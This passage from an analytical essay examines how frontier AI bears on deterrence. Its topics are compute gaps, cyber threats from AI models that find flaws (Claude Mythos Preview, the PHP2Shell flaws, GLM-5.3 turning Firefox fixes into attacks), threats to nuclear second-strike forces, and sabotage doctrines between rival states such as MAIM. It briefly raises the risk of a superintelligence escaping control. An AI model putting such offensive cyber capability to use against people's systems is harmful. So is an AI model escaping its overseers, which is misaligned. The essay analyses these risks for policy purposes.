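Time horizons may exaggerate the leader's practical advantage. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the charts suggest. He also finds that the 80 per cent success horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the gap in useful work is well below fourfold.

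The lag could also grow if leaders use AI to speed up their research. METR examined Anthropic and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but Infobae notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain.

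Suppose a follower is seven months behind and keeps its old pace while the leader moves twice as fast. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 12, so the follower is 19 months behind at its own pace. Published measurements do not show the gap widening like this so far. AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities had narrowed from 6–10 months for earlier models to 4–7 months. Followers may also be using AI to speed up, or the leaders' gains may still be in unreleased models.

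### Compute does not copy

Anyone who has a copy of a model still needs many chips to run it on a large scale. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). If each takes half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. But just holding the model in memory takes 18 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and producing a thousand times the output takes roughly a thousand times as many chips.

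The number of copies of a model that a state can run at once is its compute divided by the compute each copy needs. A follower with the same model as the leader and a tenth of the compute can run about a tenth as many copies, so if the leader has a million AI systems doing research, the follower can have about 100,000. By Segal's figures for May 2025, China could run about a fifth as many copies of the same model as the United States.

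More efficient models narrow this difference. Chinese developers rely heavily on designs that use only part of the model for each token, and they store weights with less precision to save memory. If this halves the compute each copy needs, a state with a tenth of its rival's compute can run a fifth as many copies. American companies use the same methods, though, so the advantage may not last.

Compute is also growing quickly, mostly for those who already have a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If a country's purchases stayed flat, its share of new compute would halve in that time. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2025, Anthropic spent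 over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

A follower can rent chips abroad, smuggle them past export controls or make its own. Chan told the committee that Chinese-made chips took 41 per cent of China's market in 2025, but Chinese factories still struggle to produce advanced chips in large numbers. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and is less sure what happens later.

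Having fewer copies of an AI model is a serious handicap for a country that wants AI to do much of the work in its economy or laboratories, but it matters less for a task that needs to succeed only once. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

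## Can AI capability itself deter an attack?

A model that can break into software for about $1,000 a time is useful to an attacker. Some people think AI will also prevent attacks, because fear of a country's AI will stop others from attacking it, as fear of nuclear weapons does now.

### Palantir's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Palantir, the company that built Maven. Its chief executive, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, made the case in *The Technological Republic* (2025), which has a chapter called "End of the Atomic Age". In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, Palantir argued that the atomic age is ending, that the next era of deterrence will rest on AI, and that American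 companies must build AI weapons because adversaries will not stop to debate whether to build them.

Karp and Zamiska want a new Manhattan Project to develop AI weapons, which Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) lists as targeting systems, drone swarms and robots. They want America and its allies to keep exclusive control of the most advanced ones, and they expect such weapons to do more than nuclear weapons to deter a great-power war. The Nation (2025) points out that this programme would bring Palantir and similar companies billions of dollars of public money, which is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make it wrong.

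The reasoning seems to be that rivals will build AI weapons whatever the United States does, that the country with the best ones would win a war, and that enemies will not start a war they know they would lose. This leaves out what the United States would threaten to do, which countries it would threaten, and why they would believe it.

A nuclear power threatens to destroy an attacker's cities. Karp and Zamiska open their book with Schelling's remark that "the power to hurt is bargaining power", but drone swarms and targeting systems serve mainly to defeat armies. They are closer to what Schelling called brute force, which an enemy with similar weapons can cancel out. That explains why Karp and Zamiska want exclusive control, which nuclear deterrence does not need. If Chinese developers stay about seven months behind, the United States would have to keep advancing to preserve a deterrent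 that depends on its lead.

The threat also has to deter countries with nuclear weapons, since America's great-power rivals have them. If American drones could sink any fleet China sent to sea, China would be less likely to send one. But both countries would still have nuclear missiles and would still avoid a war that might lead to their use. AI would then add to nuclear deterrence without replacing it, unless it could also disable nuclear forces.

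Palantir's argument about credibility is stronger. Hardly anyone believes a government would start a nuclear war over a cut undersea cable, but it might well respond with drones or a cyberattack. Other governments have also noticed how AI affects war. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that the war between the United States and Iran had shown AI's pivotal role in conflict and had given the advantage to the more technologically advanced side, according to Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*. Yet Iran, which faced this technology directly in that war, is still attacking ships.

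### Why cyber threats are hard to make

A government would mainly use frontier AI to punish an attacker through cyberattacks. It could threaten to shut down the attacker's ports, banks or power grid, but it would have to convince the attacker that it was able to do so.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains why it is difficult to deter an attack with cyber operations, and concludes that they are "far better suited for winning than warning". A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw that the target doesn't know about. A threat detailed enough to convince the target also lets it repair the flaw, and the target cannot tell a vaguer threat from a bluff. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because seeing a missile does not help anyone stop it. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars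 to develop, and engineers fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

Older technologies had the same problem. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but American leaders kept this secret because the Soviet Union might have made its submarines quieter if it had known. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that a spy ring eventually gave the secret away and that the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

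Green and Long also describe cases in which revealing a secret made sense. In 1983 the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that the Soviet Union was lying about a Korean airliner it had shot down. The disclosure made sense because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures. Later in the 1980s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the adversary may not be able to counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details.

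This is harder with software, because the effect often reveals the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay allow some exceptions. A reputation for skill may discourage serious attacks in general, even if it cannot support a particular threat. Some intrusions also take so long to remove that an attacker could reveal them during a crisis and still use them.

The defender also has to punish the right country, and cyberattacks can be hard to trace. A country that may be blamed for somebody else's attack gains less by holding back. Suppose the defender would blame it 70 per cent of the time when it attacks and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Attacking then raises its chance of being blamed by only 50 percentage points, so a threat to do 200 in damage deters it only as much as a guaranteed loss of 100 for attacking. The problem is smaller when an attacker wants a concession, since its demands help to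 identify it.

Governments can avoid some of these problems by threatening to retaliate by other means. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* notes that a country can answer a cyberattack with bombs, just as it can answer a land invasion with its navy. But in that case the threat of bombing is the deterrent, and AI at most helps identify the attacker.

### Does an ability to find new flaws solve the problem?

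Gartzke and Lindsay were writing about attacks that took people months or years to prepare. A frontier model may find new security flaws every day. Its owner could reveal one as proof, let the target repair it, and still have others. An article in War on the Rocks, written soon after hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid, had already proposed selective revealing to make cyber threats believable. An owner with a steady supply of flaws loses much less by revealing one.

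But the supply has to last. If a state knows *n* separate ways into a rival's power grid, and each has a chance *s* of still working when the state needs it, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If a state has ten ways in, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent. If the rival scans its own software with a similar model and cuts each one's chance, *s*, to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls to 40 per cent. After getting in, the state still has to cause the damage it threatened. A general ability to find flaws therefore avoids the disclosure problem only while its owner finds flaws faster than the target repairs them.

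### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest thing to a public demonstration of such an ability came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before others had similar models. It offered up to $100 million of free use.

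Anthropic described only flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the unrepaired ones, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the two match. A government could build a record of true claims in the same way. This would improve its reputation more than it would strengthen any current threat, because the proof comes only after someone has repaired the flaw.

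*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that some security experts doubted Anthropic's claims and that Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, supports about half of what Anthropic said. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

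Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but spending on the search had probably jumped too. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that experts and earlier AI tools had already checked thoroughly. People still had to check its work. At the security company Palo Alto Networks, about 30 per cent of the findings from Mythos and other new models were wrong at first, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

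Chinese officials took Mythos seriously anyway. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, relaying a Bloomberg report from August, says they feared the United States could use the model as an offensive weapon and resented having no access to it. They were drafting possible sanctions in case Washington acted first. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in September Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

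So a general ability can frighten a rival without revealing any weakness the rival can fix. It is much less clear that the fear deterred anyone. Chen called for stricter party control of AI and for self-reliance in key technologies, including advanced chips. In Cowhig's translation (2026), he describes AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae (*El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros*, 2026) that Beijing was in effect drawing a red line before talks with the United States. China has shown no public sign of giving up any operation because of Mythos, although successful deterrence would be hard to see.

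The United States had also not threatened to attack China with Mythos if China took a specific action, or promised to leave it alone otherwise. China therefore could not make itself safer by holding back, so its sensible response was to strengthen its defences and build similar models. It may not need long to build them. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

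### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders began racing to repair two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, before attackers could exploit them. The flaws were more than a decade old. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, researchers identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif built working attacks, partly with frontier AI. OpenAI and the Google-owned security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers said that exploiting the flaws was close to the limit of what people could do unaided, and that AI had made it substantially easier.

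PHP's developers were preparing a fix when the details leaked on 20 October. They released the fix the next day, a day earlier than planned, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions by the following day. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. On 23 October, more than 34 million installations were still vulnerable, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*.

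The damage was smaller than these numbers suggest. Some security firms reported successful attacks early on, but Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported on 26 October that the first attacks confirmed by outside experts hit only decoy servers, which a researcher had set up to attract attackers. Cloudflare had put protections in place about nine hours before the public announcement. The defenders were also lucky that people who wanted to repair the flaws had found them first and had been working on them for over two months, because attackers needed only hours once they had the details.

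A government that had secretly saved these flaws for a crisis would have lost most of their value that week. Three teams found them within a few months, and this should happen more often once several countries have similar models. Keeping the flaws secret would also have left the country's own websites open to anyone else who found them, because its ministries and companies use PHP too. Keeping a missile that could hit a rival's power station does not leave a country's own power stations exposed in this way.

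### Why denial may suit AI better

AI that finds software flaws can also help fix them, which supports deterrence by denial. A government loses little by announcing that it has repaired its networks, and it doesn't need to know who might attack or convince anyone that it would retaliate. Other countries also have less reason to fear an attack from a government that improves its defenses than from one that stockpiles secret flaws, although a well-protected country may feel freer to attack others.

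By June, Anthropic's partners had used its AI model Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and health care, across more than 15 countries. People now find flaws faster than they can confirm and repair them. Anthropic says many partners also use the model to write repairs, but someone still has to test and install them. IBTimes UK cites a scan that found about 884,000 machines running versions of PHP that no longer get standard support, and some will probably never get a repair.

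Formal verification could prevent many software flaws. Engineers state exactly what a program must never do, such as read memory that belongs to another program. They write a mathematical proof that no input can make the program do it, and a computer checks the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few programs had them. AI can speed up the work, which would make proofs practical for much more software. But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state, and it doesn't help when an employee gives away a password.

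Cheap drones could do something similar for territory. Governments that start wars often expect to win quickly and easily, and a defender can deter them by making that unlikely. Suppose a drone has only a 1 per cent chance of disabling a landing ship. Two hundred would have an 87 per cent chance and, at $50,000 each, would cost $10 million, far less than a large warship. The defender can display them publicly because most weapons, as Green and Long note of tanks and missiles, still work after the enemy learns about them. Karp and Zamiska's claim about swarms is most convincing in this form, and it doesn't require exclusive control of the best AI. But weaker states can use the same method. Iran has used cheap drones to make the United States use up interceptors that cost millions of dollars each.

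Better warning helps deter attacks because many plans for a quick victory depend on surprise. AI that searches satellite images could reveal troops gathering sooner, giving the defender time to move its forces and call on allies. But warning doesn't always deter. In early 2022, the United States publicised Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. A false alarm could also lead a nervous defender to strike first.

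The usual objection to denial in cyberspace is that an attacker needs only one flaw. S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang argue in The Wire China that even an inferior model may find a flaw that Mythos missed. They add that companies repair software slowly because repairs require money, staff and approval. Attackers can also do without the best models. All but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) involved models below the Mythos class.

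Suppose a country's software has 1,000 serious flaws and its model finds and repairs 95 per cent of them. If an attacker's weaker model has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the remaining 50, it has only about a one in 200 chance of finding none. The defender does much better if weaker models mostly find the same flaws as stronger ones. Some evidence suggests they do. Three teams found the PHP flaws, and a start-up called AISLE says that small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos. An attacker also often needs to complete several steps to do serious damage. If there are four steps and each has an even chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time.

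Even a low chance of success may not discourage attempts if they cost almost nothing. Without a threat of punishment, an attack is worth trying when

*q* × *B* > *K*

where *q* is the chance of success, *B* the benefit and *K* the cost of trying. If the benefit is 100 and an attempt costs 10, the defender has to get *q* below 10 per cent. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to 1, the defender has to get it below 1 per cent. Denial is therefore more likely to deter an operation like Stuxnet, because a government that must spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars has to ask whether the flaws will still be there when it is ready. Someone who points an automated tool at millions of websites can just wait to see which ones let it in.

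## Could a lead in AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Frontier AI seems unlikely to deter attacks the way nuclear weapons do, but a large lead in AI might defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the leading state could destroy or block the rival's nuclear weapons, it could threaten the rival without fearing retaliation. Otherwise, the rival could still answer an intolerable demand by threatening to destroy cities, even if its economy and army had fallen far behind.

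Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think that how much a state can win by leading in AI depends on whether that lead could defeat nuclear deterrence. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage on the issues Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but they can't coerce it much either. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who builds AGI first.

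An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying the rival's nuclear forces (which strategists call counterforce), cutting those forces off from their commanders, or shooting down the missiles they fire. In practice, it would probably need to do some of each.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one may lose everything it hoped to gain. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other.

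AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a large fleet of satellites that scan the sea surface with radar for the wakes of moving submarines. Other satellites would use lasers, which in clear weather might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine detected.

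Two recent studies of submarine detection suggest that using a lead in AI to defeat nuclear deterrence would be very difficult. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that better software cannot fully make up for a quieter submarine, because a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms, and the submarine's side can cause still more with jamming and decoys. New sensors and drones may also help the defender more than the attacker, because Russia and China keep their missile submarines in seas near home, where they can install and guard such equipment more easily than a distant enemy can. American submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Stefanick expects all three fleets to remain reliable for at least 20 years. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found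 that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and that it does so gradually.

Others disagree. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) describes a study that concluded submarines would probably lose their advantages within about 30 years. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Bracken thinks that AI and other technologies already make it possible to track moving targets, including submarines. His example is an insurance company's app that tracks a car through the driver's phone, but that works because the phone reports its position, which a submerged submarine doesn't do.

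Forecasts like Stefanick's could become outdated sooner if AI speeds up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine undersea sensing advancing ten times faster from 2030. Twenty years of ordinary progress would then take two, far less than the decades a navy expects to keep a submarine. But the sea would remain noisy, and a defender with good AI could also speed up its research on quieter submarines and better decoys.

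Mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles, look easier for AI to find. American satellites and other sensors probably collect more data than analysts can examine, and software that recognises the trucks could greatly reduce the area to search. The defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, using tunnels, building decoy trucks and moving more often. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that an attacker who finds a launcher still has to get a weapon to it. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be up to 7 kilometres away after ten minutes and 20 kilometres away after thirty, so the area to attack grows about ninefold.

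Pimpale's answer is to strike without warning in peacetime. In his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he notes that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. But a defender that starts to worry can send out more of both.

### Disrupting command and stopping missiles

A state can retaliate only if somebody detects the attack, decides to respond and gets the order to the surviving forces. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted cyberattacks on these steps the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike, and the hardest to assess. American nuclear command and control includes more than 150 separate systems. Nuclear powers use several networks with different software, and some of their bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to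 destroy.

An attacker also cannot rehearse on the real network, because the rival might mistake an intrusion for the start of a war. Breaking the chain of command may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on the authority to launch if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, though a delay would give the attacker time to hunt for surviving weapons.

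Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. This is difficult because a long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. Firing four at each warhead would give it a 96 per cent chance of stopping that warhead, but it would run out of interceptors after eleven warheads.

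Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release decoys, but most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18. Pimpale proposes about 100,000. If each extra missile requires another 1,600, that would be enough to stop about 60 missiles launched together from one area. This might be sufficient against the missiles left after a very successful first strike, but not against a full Russian salvo. A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, for example by smuggling them in or using something like Poseidon, the nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing.

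### The survival arithmetic

Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is 200 × (1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*^200. In the last column of the table, the attacker also has a missile defence with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each surviving weapon.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets through the defence |
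|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | about 1 in 28,500 | 37% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% | 98% |

Missile defence makes a large difference, which is why Pimpale's plan depends on it. But even in the middle row, the attacker has almost a one in five chance of being hit by at least one nuclear weapon.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike pays. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, the value of success has to exceed

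*D* × (1 − *π*) / *π*

where *D* is the damage from retaliation and *π* the chance of avoiding it. If *π* is 13 per cent, success has to be worth more than six times the damage. If it is 82 per cent, success only has to be worth about a fifth of the damage. The formula takes for granted that holding back is safe.

Strategists disagree about how much retaliation is tolerable. Proponents of the theory of the nuclear revolution think that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's arsenal achieves little, because the remaining weapons could still do intolerable damage. The United States has long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

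The table also assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', but many weapons share a submarine, and nearly all depend on the same commanders. Suppose instead that the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 200 weapons and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. The expected number of survivors is still two, but the chance that none survives rises from 13 to 99 per cent. If the attack fails, though, the attacker faces all 200 weapons instead of a handful.

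A failure of command would have a similar effect. If the attacker has only a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, the chance of no retaliation is 1 in 28,500. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of silencing the command system so thoroughly that no survivor fires, the chance of no retaliation rises to about 20 per cent. Sealed letters and systems like Perimeter reduce this danger because they let surviving crews act without new orders. Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. For example, if one type of decoy fools the attacker's software, dozens of launchers may survive.

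Leaders would also have to trust the estimate of *p*. To be 95 per cent sure that an attack fails against fewer than one weapon in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. They couldn't run any of them against the rival's real forces. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon.

### Could the attacker build faster than the rival responds?

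Pimpale accepts that a disarming strike is impractical today, mainly because of cost. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, even without superintelligence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. That would reverse if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while a rival with weaker AI still paid $1 million per missile.

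His figures only partly support such a large saving. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and similar costs take 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. The interceptor would still cost more than $3 million and the defence would still be losing. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing, which includes technicians and materials. Pimpale replies that many components are expensive because of engineering and testing. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

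Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2024 essay Situational Awareness, on the dominance doctrine, expects much faster change. He thinks that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In his view, tiny drones might also find and sabotage nuclear forces on the ground. He thinks a lead of a couple of years, or perhaps only months, would be decisive even against a nuclear power.

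Aschenbrenner compares a lead in AI to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a coalition can withstand the loss of 31 tanks. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defences stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. With nuclear warheads, the roughly three missiles that got through could have destroyed three cities.

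The sceptics don't deny that AI could improve sensors and weapons. Goldstein and Salib warn against underestimating AI, but also against assuming that it can do anything. They note that nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines, and that hackers can't reach them directly because they aren't networked. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that a defender with worse AI can still respond with nets and decoys, while the attacker must overcome every protection at once.

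The disagreement is mainly about time. Winter-Levy sees a dangerous window if AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt, and Lalwani accepts that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm a rival. He thinks the rival could not keep up, because the leader would answer each countermeasure faster and more cheaply. Aschenbrenner expects industry to change so quickly that the rival has little time to respond.

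The sceptics currently have the better case when the rival has its own frontier AI. The leader would need two to five years to build, and a country seven months behind would have tools as good as the leader's original ones long before the building was finished. The rival would also see thousands of interceptors going into orbit. AI can't speed up everything, and Pimpale himself expects experiments to become the bottleneck. If testing and construction take 40 per cent of a project's time, AI that did the rest instantly would make the project only two and a half times as fast.

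The sceptics' case is weaker for rivals other than China. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China can use its own AI to respond. Russia has a large arsenal but little AI industry, so it might make less effective use of the time its weapons give it. Smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons and depend more on other countries.

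The most worrying exception is a breakthrough that doesn't require building anything new. Winter-Levy says that if AI suddenly became much better at interpreting data a state already collects, that state's rivals might not know that anything had changed. They would then have no reason to move their launchers or send more submarines to sea. To attack, the state with the advantage would still have to risk its own cities on an untested analysis.

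### Fear of a disarming strike

A government can become more dangerous because it thinks its weapons are vulnerable, even if they aren't. The simplest response is to build more of them. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, doubling the arsenal from 200 to 400 cuts the chance that none survives from 13 per cent to about 2 per cent. This is a sensible precaution, but the other side may see it as preparation for an attack and build more weapons too.

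A frightened government may also rely more on launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the enemy's arrive. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could land in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states in this position have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and did not report an attack to his superiors. An officer who believed that AI had made Soviet missiles easy to destroy might have reported one.

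Leaders who fear for their own survival may let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or hand the decision to a machine. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental research suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more believable because it reduces human control. With less human control, a false alarm could also start a war.

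*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with little confidence in their second strike are the most likely to take risks with AI. More secure states have less reason to. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is not currently prioritizing nuclear operations in its adoption of AI. China and the United States also agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

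Uncertainty can also discourage governments from going to war. Lonergan describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may work as a "fog of war machine" by helping states deceive each other. An attacker that can't tell real launchers from fake ones has a good reason to wait. But the defender may not know how badly it has confused the attacker, so it may still feel unsafe.

Public claims about AI can add to the fear. Lalwani wants officials to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon that their country must build first. A rival that believes them may expand its arsenal or shorten its decision times years before anyone can build the weapon.

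### Dominance without a nuclear monopoly

A state could gain much from AI without being able to disarm its nuclear rivals. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for the United States were too low for a nuclear threat to be believable. The side with stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win such wars. If China had far better AI, the United States might be unable to stop it from expanding in the South China Sea, but could still deter an invasion of American territory. Goldstein and Salib think proxy wars might become more common, because the leading state could start them with little fear of losing.

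With dominance below the nuclear level, the leader in AI would win most conventional wars, and perhaps most economic and cyber contests, but its nuclear rivals could still retaliate if it threatened their survival. A strategic monopoly would also require that no rival be able to retaliate. This is the version of the dominance doctrine's decisive strategic advantage that nuclear weapons obstruct.

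A state might try to move from dominance to monopoly gradually, by making a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, until its rival had little left to defend. This is dangerous because nobody knows in advance which demand will be too much. A country with weak conventional forces may also make nuclear threats earlier, because it has few other ways to resist.

A monopoly also requires the leader to deal with every nuclear rival. If it has an 82 per cent chance of escaping retaliation from each of two rivals, its chance of escaping both is only 67 per cent. But the leader might not have to attack. Pimpale suggests that it could build its forces openly and let its rivals conclude that resistance was hopeless. The American monopoly of the 1940s is a poor guide here, because a few dozen bombs could not achieve what thousands of accurate missiles and a working defence could. The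 leader would still have to convince its rivals that they would be safe after giving in, or they might use their weapons while they still could.

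## Can threats of sabotage stop a race for a decisive lead?

A country that fears a rival's future AI could sabotage the project before the rival finishes it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of such sabotage could keep any country from trying to dominate the others. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

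Palantir expects AI to deter attacks, whereas under MAIM governments threaten sabotage to deter rivals from seeking a decisive lead in AI. A government with capable hackers or long-range missiles could make this threat without any frontier AI of its own.

### How MAIM would work

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the theory, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It would fear that the rival might succeed and dictate terms to everyone else, or might lose control of a superintelligence, which could then harm every country, including the one that built it.

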